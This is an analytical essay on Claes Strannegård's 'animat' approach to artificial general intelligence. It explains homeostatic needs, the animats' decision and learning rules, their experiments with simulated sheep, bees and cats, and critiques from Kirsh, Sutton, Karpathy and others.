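# Claes Strannegård's animat path to artificial general intelligence

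## Why start from animals to build general intelligence?

Claes Strannegård, professor of cognitive science at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, has argued that researchers should approach artificial general intelligence (AGI) by building artificial animals. AGI means AI that can learn and solve problems across roughly the range that humans can. The artificial animals can be simulated or robotic. They sense their surroundings, act on them, and have needs, such as energy and water, that they must keep satisfying to survive.

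Strannegård came to animals from work on human reasoning. In *New professor is creating AI that imitates animal cognition*, a University of Gothenburg interview on his promotion, he described earlier research in which he used what psychologists know about the limits of human cognition to write more effective AI programs, including programs that solve IQ tests. He had also built computer models of how people solve logic problems. Outside the university, he started and ran several IT companies, and he helped organise the 2023 international conference on AGI in Stockholm.

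### Needs, rewards and Wilson's animat

Homeostasis is how a living body keeps its internal conditions, such as temperature and blood sugar, within limits it can survive. Strannegård's models represent each need as a number between 0 and 1. *Combining Evolution and Learning in Computational Ecosystems* (Strannegård, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes a version in which an animal starves when its energy reaches 0 and is full at 1, when it gains nothing by eating more. Pain is represented by a need for bodily "integrity", whose value falls as pain rises. Body temperature has two numbers, one for warmth and one for coolness, and both are 1 when the temperature is right. A high value for one need cannot make up for a low value for another, so an animal that lacks food cannot compensate by drinking water.

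Reinforcement learning means learning which actions to take from the rewards and punishments that follow them. In many AI systems, a programmer decides what counts as a reward, such as points in a game. A homeostatic agent, whose only goal is to keep its needs satisfied, gets its rewards from changes in its own body. If drinking raises its water level from 0.5 to 0.6, the rise of 0.1 is the reward, and a fall in the level is a punishment.

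The American researcher Stewart Wilson coined the word "animat", for artificial animal, in 1986. Strannegård, Svangård and colleagues (2018), in *Learning and Decision-making in Artificial Animals*, quote his four conditions. An animal exists in a sea of sensory signals, of which only some matter at any moment. It can act in ways that change those signals. Some signals, such as those that come with eating or pain, have a special status. The animal acts to approximately optimise how often these special signals occur. Strannegård's needs are more specific than Wilson's special signals, because they involve internal levels that the animal must keep up, which none of the four conditions mentions.

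Hahm (2025) recounts in *Experiments in Advancing the Evolution of Artificial Animals* that Wilson's first animat lived in a two-dimensional world of text characters, where Wilson measured how long it took to find food. In 1991 Wilson turned the idea into a research method, the "animat path to AI". He complained that standard AI modelled isolated human skills and ignored that real creatures live in sensory environments and have varying needs. He proposed simulating whole animals instead, starting with simple ones, and putting them in progressively harder environments. This requires a way to rank environments by difficulty and a measure of how efficiently an animat copes with them. Strannegård adopted the method and extended its aim from AI to AGI.

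### The argument, step by step

Strannegård and colleagues start from a definition by the physicist P. J. van Heerden, for whom intelligent behaviour means repeatedly satisfying one's psychological needs in diverse situations on the basis of past experience. The definition does not distinguish people from other animals. Strannegård and colleagues argue that because humans are animals, human intelligence is a special case of animal intelligence, and psychology is a special case of ethology, the study of animal behaviour.

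The 2018 paper's strategy also assumes that the same fundamental mechanisms shape the nervous systems of animals from fruit flies to elephants, and that scientists have already identified many of these mechanisms and modelled them on computers. The 2020 paper argues that spiders, fish and birds perceive, decide, learn, reproduce and die in strikingly similar ways, despite their very different bodies. If that is right, a programmer can model both a frog and a bee with one generic animat, whose body, needs and memory vary while the rules by which it learns and decides stay fixed.

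An animat has to solve the same problem as all animals, which is to survive and reproduce in some ecosystem. Researchers can make this problem gradually harder by adding more complex terrain or other animals. The strategy is therefore to refine the generic animat until it can survive in ever broader classes of environments. This is attractive partly because, while a chess program and a theorem prover have no common scale, researchers can judge any animat in any world by how long it stays alive and how well it meets its needs.

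Strannegård and colleagues want a computer model that represents each animal individually, including how its cognition develops. Existing models of animals were mostly of little use for this. Ecologists often model a population as a quantity, such as tonnes of fish, and link the quantities by equations, so the model contains no individuals that could learn. Some models in evolutionary game theory contain individuals, but these do not learn during their lives.

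Strannegård also criticized mainstream AI when the Swedish foundation Torsten Söderbergs stiftelse granted him 414,000 kronor in 2017 and a further 256,000 in 2018. His target was deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks. According to the 2017 project summary, AI programs have a fixed architecture, which someone trains "once and for all" for a specific task. The 2018 summary adds that programmers must tailor the architecture to each application. Both summaries note that AI could drive a car and beat the world champion at Go, yet no household robot could help with the dishes, the laundry and the cleaning. Strannegård proposed instead to imitate the plasticity of natural nervous systems with a network that keeps changing its own structure. The 2018 paper cites neural networks that add units as they learn, so his criticism applies to common practice, not to all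 neural networks.

### Does the path lead to AGI automatically?

In 2020 Strannegård and colleagues started from the premise that humans are animals and drew the very strong conclusion that the animat path "automatically leads" to AGI. They reasoned that human intelligence is a special case of animal intelligence, which is a special case of animal behaviour, and that general intelligence as people usually define it is a special case of human intelligence.

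The inference holds only for a finished project, since a model of all animal behaviour would include human behaviour and therefore general intelligence. But the animat path is a proposal about where to begin, and the premise that humans are animals doesn't settle that. It supports starting from people equally well, because a model of a person doing algebra is also a model of an animal. It also gives no reason to expect that the rules that keep a simulated sheep alive will produce algebra after enough refinement.

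Evolution gives the path better support. Natural selection built human intelligence on top of simpler animal intelligence, and Hahm takes this as a reason to think that artificial animals could climb the same "ladder of intelligence". The history of life shows that simple nervous systems can evolve into human minds. It is much weaker evidence that engineers can repeat the process in a reasonable time, or that any given level of animal intelligence leads to a higher one. Fruit flies, for example, are very successful products of evolution but are not evolving towards the ability to do mathematics.

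The philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh raised the same doubt when Wilson's method was new. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, was responding to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who built insect-like robots from layers of simple controllers with almost no internal model of the world. Brooks (1991), in *Intelligence Without Reason*, argued that the design of computers had shaped AI's models of thought, and that intelligence in biological systems is completely different. According to Kirsh, Brooks thought that about 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts, and that people would have to understand this activity before they could understand the rest.

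Kirsh agreed with much of this. A person can finish a jigsaw puzzle largely by looking, because the pieces and the gaps contain enough cues to settle each move. But he objected that perception can guide behaviour only where such cues are present. Someone making tea for guests has to remember how many are coming and allot cups and biscuits before pouring. Taking advice, predicting what another person will do, and preparing for a danger still out of sight also depend on things that nobody can currently perceive. For these, Kirsh argued, a creature needs concepts, by which he meant representations it can apply to many objects and recombine to think about situations that do not exist. Success with wandering and obstacle avoidance did not convince him that Brooks had found the way to produce such abilities.

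Kirsh's criticism of Brooks's robots applies only partly to Strannegård's animats, which learn from experience and add new patterns to their memories when a result surprises them. But the animat's design resembles one of his targets, the "refrigerator model of desire", in which a creature opens the fridge and chooses according to its current levels of hunger and thirst. This works for a few simple wants. A person who passes up a dull breakfast for the sake of a five-course lunch is weighing taste, comfort, diet and the future, and Kirsh thought that such weighing requires concepts. The animat is somewhat subtler than the fridge model because it also considers how an action would set back its other needs, but a handful of levels still drives everything it does. Strannegård and colleagues list a working memory and a component for rewriting symbols as possible additions that would enable symbolic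 learning and reasoning, so in 2018 the animat still lacked what Kirsh regarded as the hard part. Kirsh also used a household robot as his example, to show why the insect approach would fall short.

### One set of mechanisms or many?

Research on animals also poses a difficulty for the premise about shared mechanisms. In 1994 the Lund cognitive scientist Balkenius reviewed decades of experiments in *Biological Learning and Artificial Intelligence* and concluded that general laws of learning do not exist. He argued that animals rely on many interacting learning mechanisms and on innate behaviours, and that any attempt to build AI on one or a few simple principles is "bound to fail".

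His best example is a 1966 experiment by John Garcia and Robert Koelling. They gave some rats water that set off a flashing light and a noise whenever they touched it, and gave others water that tasted of saccharine. Afterwards they either shocked the rats or made them ill. Rats that were shocked after the bright, noisy water avoided it the next day, and rats that fell ill after the sweet water avoided that. The rats learned almost nothing from the other two pairings, light and noise with illness and taste with shock. Rats also learn almost at once to run from a shock, but they have great trouble learning to press a bar to prevent one, unless pressing it gets them out of the box.

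In 1930, a researcher named Macfarlane trained rats to swim through a maze to food and then drained the maze. The rats ran to the goal with hardly an error, which suggests that they had learned more than a set of swimming movements. An agent that had stored only the value of each swimming movement at each spot would have had to learn the route again.

This evidence counts against the idea that a few uniform rules are enough, but not against the claim that species have mechanisms in common. Rats, pigeons and people might share a collection of special-purpose mechanisms. In the 2018 model, every combination of pattern, action and need begins with the same value, so an animat can learn to treat a light as a sign of illness as readily as a taste. Strannegård does allow for some innate behaviour. An animat can have reflexes, and in the 2020 model each animat inherits a network shaped by evolution.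 But a reflex is a ready-made response, whereas the bias in Garcia and Koelling's rats was in what they could learn.

Strannegård's papers are also inconsistent about how much is known of the mechanisms. In 2018 he and his co-authors wrote that science had already identified and modelled many of them. In 2020 Strannegård and colleagues disclaimed biological realism because "we are unaware how cognition actually works in any animal". If the later statement is right, the similarity between flies and elephants cannot justify the particular rules in the model, and the case for those rules has to rest on what the animats manage to do.

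### The route through language

Strannegård and colleagues ended the 2018 paper by placing the animat path "in sharp contrast" to AGI strategies that focus on IQ tests, theorem proving, language comprehension and strategic board games. Since then, AI has advanced furthest in two of those areas, theorem proving and language comprehension. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that AI models had reached the gold-medal standard that year at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. The techniques behind such systems grew out of learning to predict human text, which involves neither a body nor hunger.

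Language models have also directed robots. In 2022, Google researchers connected one to a mobile robot in a kitchen, in a system called SayCan. Given a request in everyday language, the model estimated which of the robot's skills would be useful next, and a second component estimated whether the robot could carry out that skill from where it stood. The engineers had to train the skills separately, so SayCan was still far from a robot that could run a household. But it reversed the order of the animat path, since the model had language before it had a body. Language models also make half of the complaint in the grant summaries out of date, because one general-purpose model can take on such different work without anyone tailoring a new architecture for each application.

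Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, supported the other half of the complaint, about systems that learn once and then stop, in the same 2025 interview with Patel. If people understood a squirrel, he said, "we'd be almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence". He called language a small veneer on top. Animals try things and see what happens, and on his account no animal learns from examples of the correct action, which is how a language model learns from text. He argued that such a model has no goal in the world and no way to find out while it works whether it said the right thing.

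Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed, and the two give another reason in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The world is far more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation, which it must keep adjusting to the part of the world it is in. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echo, like a bat. Human experts would first have to work out which data to train it on, unless it could learn from its own flights. A language model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, do not change while people use it, and Sutton finds it odd that anyone expects lasting expertise from such a system.

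Sutton's argument is the strongest current one for something like Strannegård's position, but it supports only part of that position. Sutton wants agents that learn continually from reward, but he does not require them to get hungry. He says that such an agent could operate entirely on the internet, for instance by routing packets of data.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, replied to Sutton within days. In *Animals vs Ghosts*, Karpathy (2025) doubts that animals show what learning from scratch can achieve. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within a few dozen minutes, which it could not do if it started from random twitches. Most of its ability comes from evolution and is stored in its DNA. Engineers cannot rerun evolution, but training on internet text, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution", is a practical way to avoid starting from nothing before applying reinforcement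 learning. The result is a different kind of mind, a "ghost" distilled from human documents, which may be to animals what planes are to birds. He also points out that language models adapt to what they read within a conversation and can keep notes in files, so they learn something in use even though their weights stay fixed.

A zebra's inborn abilities are a problem for any animat that starts with an empty memory. Strannegård's 2020 model partly addresses this by letting evolution shape the network that an animat has at birth. But the simulation must then supply an evolutionary history as well as a lifetime of learning, and Karpathy turns to text instead because that history is so hard to simulate.

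### A necessary route, or one that might work?

Strannegård's papers mostly claim that the animat path is one way to reach AGI, not that AGI is impossible without it. The 2018 paper calls the path "very promising and natural", and even the 2020 claim that it "automatically leads" to AGI does not rule out other paths.

Other writers come closer to claiming that AGI has to start from animals. *Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) treats internal drives such as hunger, thirst and curiosity as a critical component of any generally intelligent agent, because an agent without them could not succeed in a dangerous and changing world. This argument depends largely on Minai's definition of general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf, since an agent with no drives has no interests of its own. If AGI instead means the ability to learn and solve problems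 across the human range, the argument doesn't show that it needs hunger. Language models have solved Olympiad problems without it, and the claim that only the animat path can produce AGI now looks hard to defend. The narrower claim that AGI will require continual learning is still defensible. Animals are good evidence that such learning is possible, and Patel, who challenged Sutton on most points, conceded that all mammals learn this way and current AI systems do not. But an engineer could add continual learning to a language model, and Karpathy expects that developers may make language models more like animals over time.

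The success of language models does not refute the weaker claim, since one route working does not rule out another. The evidence for that claim has to come from what the animats achieve as their worlds get harder. In 2020 Strannegård and colleagues said that their generic animat already possessed general intelligence "in a primitive form". Three years later Strannegård told the University of Gothenburg that his personal goal, which he had not yet reached, was to create an AI program that can match a fruit fly at adapting and surviving in environments it has never seen.

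## How does an artificial animal decide and learn from its needs?

Strannegård wrote the 2018 paper with Nils Svangård, David Lindström, Joscha Bach and Bas Steunebrink. Their generic animat repeats the same loop at every tick, or discrete moment of time, until it dies. It reads its senses, finds the stored patterns that match them, and chooses an action. Then it reads its needs again, adjusts its estimate of the action's value, and sometimes changes its memory. A shorter conference paper, *Generic animats* (Strannegård, Svangård and colleagues, 2017), had already outlined this design for animats in block worlds such as Minecraft.

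### Senses and memory

The animat's memory is a graph, a set of nodes connected by arrows. Strannegård and colleagues use six types of node. A SENSOR node is either on or off; one might come on when the animat sees green, for example. A NEED node holds the level of one need and has no arrows. An AND node comes on when all the nodes that point to it are on, and a SEQ node comes on when its inputs have come on in a particular order. If each key of a piano had its own sensor, an AND node could represent a chord and a SEQ node a melody. An ACTION node switches on MOTOR nodes, either together or one after another, and the MOTOR nodes move the body. An arrow straight from a perceived pattern to an ACTION node is a reflex. The arrows have no weights, unlike the connections in an ordinary neural network, so a person can read the graph and see what each node represents.

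Many nodes can be active at once, but the animat bases its decisions only on the top-active ones, which are the most detailed nodes that match what it currently senses. Suppose its nodes are "red", "green", "blue" and "green AND blue". When it sees green and blue, only "green AND blue" is top-active. If it also sees red, "red" is top-active too, because no node combines red with the other colours.

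The animat's needs come from MicroPsi, Bach's design for a complete artificial mind, which builds on the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory. In MicroPsi, each need has a target value and a current value, and the gap between them produces an urge. Satisfying a need generates pleasure, frustrating it generates pain, and the agent learns from both. Some needs are mental. Bach (2015), in *MicroPsi FutureAI Spring 2016*, lists competency and the reduction of uncertainty as "cognitive urges", so a MicroPsi agent can explore because exploring satisfies a need. The animats in the 2018 experiments have only bodily needs. They explore because the program has a fixed probability of replacing their chosen action with a random one.

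### Choosing for the worst-off need

Vitality is the level of the animat's least satisfied need. If xᵢ is the level of need i, then

vitality = minᵢ xᵢ

An animat with water at 0.8 and energy at 0.6 has a vitality of 0.6, and it dies when its vitality reaches 0.

To decide what to do, the animat also has to estimate how each action will change each need. For every perception node b, action a and need i, it stores a local Q-value, Qᵢ(b, a), and a reliability, Rᵢ(b, a). The reliability is 1/(SD + 1), where SD is the standard deviation of the values that this Q-value has had so far. A steady estimate therefore counts for more than one that has jumped around. If several nodes are top-active, the animat takes a weighted average over them:

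Eᵢ(a) = Σ Qᵢ(b, a) · Rᵢ(b, a) / Σ Rᵢ(b, a)

It then chooses the action with the highest value of

minᵢ [xᵢ + λ · Eᵢ(a)]

where λ sets how much expected changes count compared with present levels. In words, the animat works out where each action would leave each need, looks only at the need that would be worst off, and picks the action for which that need does best.

Strannegård and colleagues call the reliability formula a first attempt, and it has little effect at the scale of their experiments. A Q-value with a standard deviation of 0.1 still gets a weight of 0.91, while one that doesn't vary gets 1. An action the animat has never tried also gets 1, even though no experience supports its Q-value. In the 2020 version, Strannegård and colleagues dropped the weights and took a plain average.

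### A sheep on the grass

Their simplest experiment, Sheep world 1, illustrates the rule. A sheep with two needs, energy and water, lives on three blocks: grass, sand and water. It sees green on the grass, red on the sand and blue on the water, and it can eat, drink, or step left or right. Eating on the grass adds 0.1 to its energy and takes 0.001 from its water. Drinking on the water block adds 0.1 to its water and takes 0.001 from its energy. Eating or drinking on the wrong block takes 0.05 from both, and a step takes 0.001 from both.

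The table shows where each action would leave a sheep that is standing on the grass. It counts only the immediate changes and sets λ to 1.

| Action | Hungry sheep (energy 0.6, water 0.8): lower need afterwards | Thirsty sheep (energy 0.8, water 0.3): lower need afterwards | Thirsty sheep: sum of needs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat | 0.700 | 0.299 | 1.199 |
| Drink | 0.550 | 0.250 | 1.000 |
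| Step | 0.599 | 0.299 | 1.098 |

The hungry sheep eats. For the thirsty sheep, eating and stepping tie at 0.299, because each uses the same small amount of water. Taking the minimum stops extra energy from making up for thirst, but it is not enough to make the sheep go to the water.

A rule that added up the needs would do worse, because it would make the thirsty sheep eat whenever the gain in energy far exceeded the loss of water. Even with a full stomach, the sheep would stay on the grass, because it would lose 0.001 of energy by taking a step and could replace that amount by eating another mouthful. It would die of thirst after 300 ticks. To break the tie correctly, the animat has to learn where a step leads.

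### Learning what comes next

After acting, the animat reads its needs again to find its rewards. In symbols, the reward for need i is

rᵢ = xᵢ(t + 1) − xᵢ(t)

The animat then updates the Q-values of the nodes that were top-active, for the action it took. In Q-learning, the standard method that Strannegård and colleagues adapted, an action's value includes the value of the situation it leads to. Let M be the best value of Eᵢ that any action offers at the next tick. As the 2018 paper prints the update, the new value is

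Qᵢ(b, a) + α · [rᵢ + γ · (M − Qᵢ(b, a))]

where α is the learning rate and γ, the discount rate, makes later rewards count for less. In the 2020 paper, the new value takes the standard form:

Qᵢ(b, a) + α · [rᵢ + γ · M − Qᵢ(b, a)]

The two differ only in whether γ multiplies the old value as well as M, but the 2018 form can let an estimate keep growing. Suppose the sheep stands on the water block and keeps drinking. It sees blue after every drink, and drinking is still the best action for its thirst, so M equals the old value and the 2018 difference is zero. Every drink that raises the water level by 0.1 then adds α × 0.1 to the estimate, and nothing lowers it. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate reaches 1, the whole range of a need, after 100 such drinks. The larger these estimates grow, the less the sheep's actual thirst affects its decisions. In the standard form, the estimate settles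 at 0.1/(1 − γ), or 0.2 if γ is 0.5.

The 2018 formula is probably a slip, and the experiments may not have depended on it, since Strannegård and colleagues describe their prototype as a simplification of the model. The code for an earlier version, *A General Model for Learning and Decision-Making in Artificial Animals* (Strannegård, Svangård and colleagues, 2017), is described in its notes as "work-in-progress".

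With the standard form and γ at 0.5, the thirsty sheep learns to leave the grass. For its water need, drinking on the water block is worth 0.2. Stepping from the sand to the water is worth half of that minus the penalty for the step, or 0.099. Stepping from the grass to the sand is likewise worth half of 0.099 minus the penalty, or 0.0485. Eating first is worth only about 0.023 because it delays the walk by a tick. The sheep therefore steps towards the water, which gives its worst-off need a score of about 0.349, against 0.323 for eating.

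A weakness of this calculation is that it values an action for each need as if the animat would go on to do whatever is best for that need alone. The same step onto the sand is also worth 0.0485 for energy, as if the sheep would turn round and graze. But the sheep cannot both drink and graze at the next opportunity. The error is harmless here because thirst determines the choice, but when needs conflict more closely, the estimates can together be higher than any single course of action could achieve.

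In the simulation, the sheep's memory had settled by tick 20, and it survived by alternating between grass and water according to which need was more pressing. A control sheep that acted at random quickly declined and died. Outliving it is a weak test, because random behaviour is fatal in this world. A sheep that acts at random and spends equal time on each block loses on average about 0.009 of each need per tick, enough to use up a full store in roughly 110 ticks. The result shows that the sheep learned something useful, but not how much the minimum rule contributed. Measuring that would require a control sheep that learned in the same way but added its needs up.

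### When the memory is too coarse

Changing the Q-values is enough only if the animat can tell apart the situations that matter. If green food is good and blue water is good, but anything both green and blue is poisonous, separate estimates for "green" and "blue" cannot represent the danger, so the animat needs a new node.

Surprise triggers this structural learning. Strannegård and colleagues define surprise as the size of the latest change in a Q-value, |new Q − old Q|. The animat is surprised when this exceeds a threshold for a node whose estimate had seemed reliable. The program keeps provisional estimates for pairs of nodes that the graph does not yet combine. It searches the pairs that were top-active together for the one that best predicted the outcome. If that prediction was close enough, the program adds an AND node for the pair. Otherwise it looks for a suitable SEQ node, which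 represents one pattern coming just before another.

The search can require a lot of computation, since a memory of 100 perception nodes has 4,950 possible AND pairs, and each pair needs its own estimates for every need and action. In 2020 Strannegård and colleagues simplified it. When a reward differs greatly from the average the animat has come to expect, the new rule picks two top-active patterns at random and merges them. This avoids keeping estimates for every possible pair but will often combine patterns unrelated to the surprise.

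A forgetting rule removes some unnecessary nodes. The animat deletes an AND node if the node's Q-values are about the same as those of one of its parts, for every action and every need. For example, if blueberries are equally good in all weather, the animat doesn't need a separate node for blueberries in sunshine.

Strannegård and colleagues illustrate structural learning with a story about a bear. It eats blueberries for the first time, is pleasantly surprised as its blood sugar rises, and stores the belief that eating berries leads to reward. Later it eats red honeysuckle berries and vomits, so it adds the node "berry AND red" and links eating red berries to punishment. It avoids all red berries for months. As winter approaches, it gets so hungry that it risks eating shiny red cranberries. They are delicious, so it adds the node "berry AND red AND shiny" and links eating those berries to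 reward.

The bear now knows enough about berries to live in that forest, though it has learned only the differences between them that affected its needs. Because it follows the most detailed matching node, each exception overrides the general rule without erasing it.

But the model does not explain why hunger makes the bear take the risk. The bear's current energy level is the same whichever action it is considering, so hunger cannot make the red berries look better than walking away. Once energy is the worst-off need, the bear in fact avoids red berries because it expects to lose energy by eating them. In the 2018 model, the bear would try the cranberries only if the program picked a random action, which is no more likely when the bear is starving than when it is full.

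### Exploring without falling off the cliff

In 2020 Strannegård and colleagues identified this constant rate of exploration as a problem. A lamprey that is feeding well on a fish should not let go to see what else is available, because the fish may swim off and leave it to starve. But if the fish dies, the lamprey has to explore. They also objected to completely random actions, since a mountain goat that makes a random move may fall to its death.

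Their refined rule gives every action a score that combines what the animat expects with a random bonus, and the animat takes the action with the highest score:

minᵢ [xᵢ + γᵢ · Eᵢ(a) + πᵢ · (random number − recent change in xᵢ)]

The random number and the parameter πᵢ both lie between 0 and 1. If πᵢ is small, randomness can affect the choice between actions the animat expects to be about equally good, but it cannot make the animat choose one it expects to be much worse. With a single need and πᵢ at 0.1, the animat will never choose an action it expects to be more than 0.1 worse than the best alternative. This protects the goat only from dangers it already knows about, because an untried leap starts with an estimate of 0. For dangers too deadly to learn about by trial and error, such as snakes, Strannegård and colleagues rely on inborn reflexes.

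The "recent change" term is meant to make the animat explore more when its needs are falling, but as printed it does not do this. The recent change in a need is the same for every action, so in an animat with one need it shifts all the scores equally without changing the choice. With several needs, the term adds a bonus to whichever need has been falling, which makes that need less likely to be the minimum and so reduces its influence. To produce the behaviour required for the lamprey, the random part itself would have to grow as the animat's situation got worse.

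The refined rule also lets an exploring animat combine existing actions. In the paper's example, a gazelle calf might never learn to run if it could not try new combinations of movements.

### Homeostatic reinforcement learning

Strannegård's animat belongs to a wider line of research known as homeostatic reinforcement learning. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, set out its best-known theory. They treat the body's condition as a point in a space with one dimension for each need, and they define "drive" as the distance from that point to an ideal one, the set point. A reward is a reduction in drive:

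reward = drive before − drive after

They proved that if an agent discounts future rewards, maximising these rewards also minimises its deviations from the set point. Without discounting, the rewards along a route add up to the difference between the drive at the start and the drive at the end, so a route that nearly kills the animal earns the same total as a safe route with the same start and end.

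The main difference from Strannegård's model is that in Keramati and Gutkin's, thirst changes the reward itself. For Strannegård's sheep, a drink that adds 0.1 gives a reward of 0.1 whether the sheep is parched or nearly full, and thirst affects only the choice of action. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, suppose the set point is 1 for both needs and drive is the straight-line distance from it. A sheep with energy at 0.8 and water at 0.3 then gets a reward of about 0.095 for a drink that adds 0.1, and about 0.02 for a mouthful of grass that adds the same amount. Eating still brings some reward because their measure lets progress on one need partly offset neglect of another, which Strannegård's minimum rule does not allow.

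Later work gives some support to keeping needs apart. In *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025) review a study by Dulberg and colleagues in which separate learners each handled one need and competed over what to do next. Together they coped better with complex environments than a single learner with a single reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues more generally that a drive is a constraint to satisfy rather than a quantity to maximise. But the field has also made progress with combined drives. Yoshida and colleagues describe agents that use deep neural networks to learn from camera images and control robot bodies. These agents are far more capable than an artificial sheep that can tell three colours apart.

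The sheep also has an advantage over a real animal because it always knows exactly how thirsty it is. Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage in *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent*. Their simulated forager sensed its needs unreliably and had a limited amount of accuracy to share among them. It survived 20 per cent of its trials when it spread the accuracy evenly, and 41 per cent when it sensed its most pressing need more accurately at the expense of the others. In a follow-up, *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026), they compared sharper sensing with a stronger preference for whatever would relieve the urgent need. Sharper sensing improved survival more in the original experiment, while the stronger preference did more to keep the worst-off need away from its lethal limit. That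 distance from the limit is close to what Strannegård calls vitality. The forager did best when it had both sharper sensing and the stronger preference.

A good definition of reward does not guarantee that an agent will learn to behave well. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents three artificial needs, which they could relieve by exploring, picking up a key and opening a door on the way to a goal. A standard learning algorithm mastered the task in 71 of 80 runs. When Metoyer added an action that reset the needs, the same algorithm succeeded in only 2 of 80. The total relief in an episode could never exceed 0.75, and in every layout that Metoyer checked, an agent could still get more reward by reaching the goal. Keramati and Gutkin's proof concerns the best possible behaviour, which this algorithm failed to find. After Metoyer added a penalty of 0.1 for each reset, the agents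 learned the task in every run.

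## What have the artificial animals learned to do?

In the simplest of eight experiments that Strannegård and colleagues published in 2018, a sheep learned to alternate between grass and water. In two of the others, a sheep had to add a node to its memory to stay alive.

In Sheep world 2, a swamp lies between the grass and the water. It is both green and blue, and a sheep that eats or drinks there vomits and loses energy and water. At tick 25 the sheep added the node "green AND blue", and it survived, while a control sheep that could not add nodes died. Sheep world 3 is a long path on which some of the water is poisonous. The poisonous water looks the same as good water, but there is always a block of sand just before it. At tick 75, when the sheep first met the sand, it added the node "red SEQ blue", which represents sand followed by water. It survived, while a control sheep that could not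 add SEQ nodes died at tick 100.

The table summarises the other five experiments.

| Animat | What it had to learn | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copepod (a tiny crustacean) | Eat algae, and swim forward rather than turn on the spot | Memory settled after about 20 ticks; it survived | Random actions; died quickly |
| Frog | Extend both hind legs at once to jump to new food | Preferred jumping from tick 3 | None |
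| Toad | Extend its hind legs in turn to crawl | Learned to crawl within 100 ticks | The same toad without sensors for its leg positions |
| Fish | Find, or stay at, the end of a row of seven blocks where it gained energy | Managed both in runs of 500 ticks | None |
| Bee | Follow scent to 12 good flowers and avoid 3 bad ones | Collected the last nectar at tick 161 | None |

Some of these tasks are easier than they sound. Extending both legs was one of the three actions the frog started with, so it did not have to invent the jump, and three ticks are enough to try each action once. The fish had a single sensor, for blue, and had little to learn beyond whether moving left or right worked better. The bee's task was harder. It had a scent sensor for each side, and both came on when the scent lay almost straight ahead. The bee learned to turn towards whichever sensor was on. At tick 7 it added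 an AND node combining the two sensors, and it learned to fly forward when that node was active. The best feature of the experiments is that the same learning rules worked for all these bodies.

Strannegård and colleagues concluded in their abstract that dynamic memory structures are "strictly more powerful" than static ones, but in the paper's conclusion they wrote only that the results "suggest" that dynamic structures are more powerful. Even the weaker claim overstates the evidence, because they built each sheep world around a pattern that the sheep's starting memory lacked, and compared the sheep with a copy that could not add the pattern. A sheep with a fixed memory that already contained "green AND blue" could have survived just as well. Three colour sensors have only eight possible combinations, so a programmer could store them all in advance. A growing memory becomes useful when there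 are too many possible patterns to store and nobody knows beforehand which ones will matter.

### A cat and 32 useless lights

Mäkeläinen, Torén and Strannegård built a world of this kind in *Efficient Concept Formation in Large State Spaces* (2018). A cat lives on a grid of nine squares with some fish, which it can smell from a distance. Eating a fish raises the cat's energy by 0.3 if a green light is on and lowers it by 0.3 if a red light is on. Another 32 lights come on at random, each a quarter of the time, and have no effect. These lights alone have 2³², or more than four billion, combinations. The best strategy is to walk to a fish and eat it only when the green light is on, but the cat has to discover this despite the irrelevant lights.

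The noise is a serious problem for an animat that averages the estimates of all its top-active nodes. On average, eight useless lights are on at any moment, and each can count as much as the fish. Mäkeläinen and colleagues therefore wrote three new rules for adding AND nodes. The first tends to pair nodes that have mixed results, such as "fish", with nodes that often accompany a reward, such as the green light. The second combines a node that has always led to reward with all the other top-active nodes, so that a useless light no longer counts separately from the reliable node. The third does the same for nodes that tend to lead to a reliable node, as the smell of a nearby fish might.

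They compared four algorithms: the improved animat, the earlier animat, ordinary Q-learning and deep Q-learning, which estimates the values of actions with a neural network. A fifth agent acted at random. They repeated the experiment 20 times for each agent and switched learning off at intervals to measure how much energy the agent could maintain. The deep Q-learner improved fastest, but the improved animat soon overtook it and stayed ahead for the rest of the 10,000 training steps. The earlier animat did worse than both but beat ordinary Q-learning. It also needed about 2,000 nodes, while the improved animat's memory settled at about 700.

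The result shows that the new rules improved on the old ones, but it is much weaker evidence against deep learning. Mäkeläinen and colleagues described their lead over the deep Q-learner as slight, and in 2020 Strannegård and colleagues called the two "similar". The neural network was also tiny, with 200 weights. That is exactly the number needed to connect 39 sensors directly to 5 actions with one extra weight for each action, so the network probably had no hidden layer and was not actually deep. And 700 nodes is a lot for such a simple strategy. Mäkeläinen and colleagues suggested that it might be better to filter out irrelevant nodes than to keep adding combinations.

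### Evolution and the claim of general intelligence

In the 2020 model, every animat has a genotype, the network it was born with, and a phenotype, its current network. The two start out identical, but learning changes only the phenotype, so the young do not inherit what their parents learned. Two animats can reproduce if they are touching, fertile and of opposite sex, and their genomes are similar enough. The program then mixes their genotypes, adds random mutations to the patterns, actions and reflexes, and divides some of the parents' energy and water among the offspring. The model needs no fitness score, because animats that survive long enough to breed pass on their genes.

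Strannegård and colleagues used two thought experiments about a barnacle to argue that a population needs both learning and evolution. The barnacle sits on a rock while green and red food drifts past. In the first, the green food is nourishing but slowly becomes toxic, while the red food is toxic but slowly becomes nourishing. A barnacle that learns can switch from green to red, but one with fixed behaviour dies. In the second, the red food is deadly. A barnacle that has to learn by trying things will eventually taste it and die, but mutation might produce barnacles with inborn reflexes to eat green food and do nothing when they see red.

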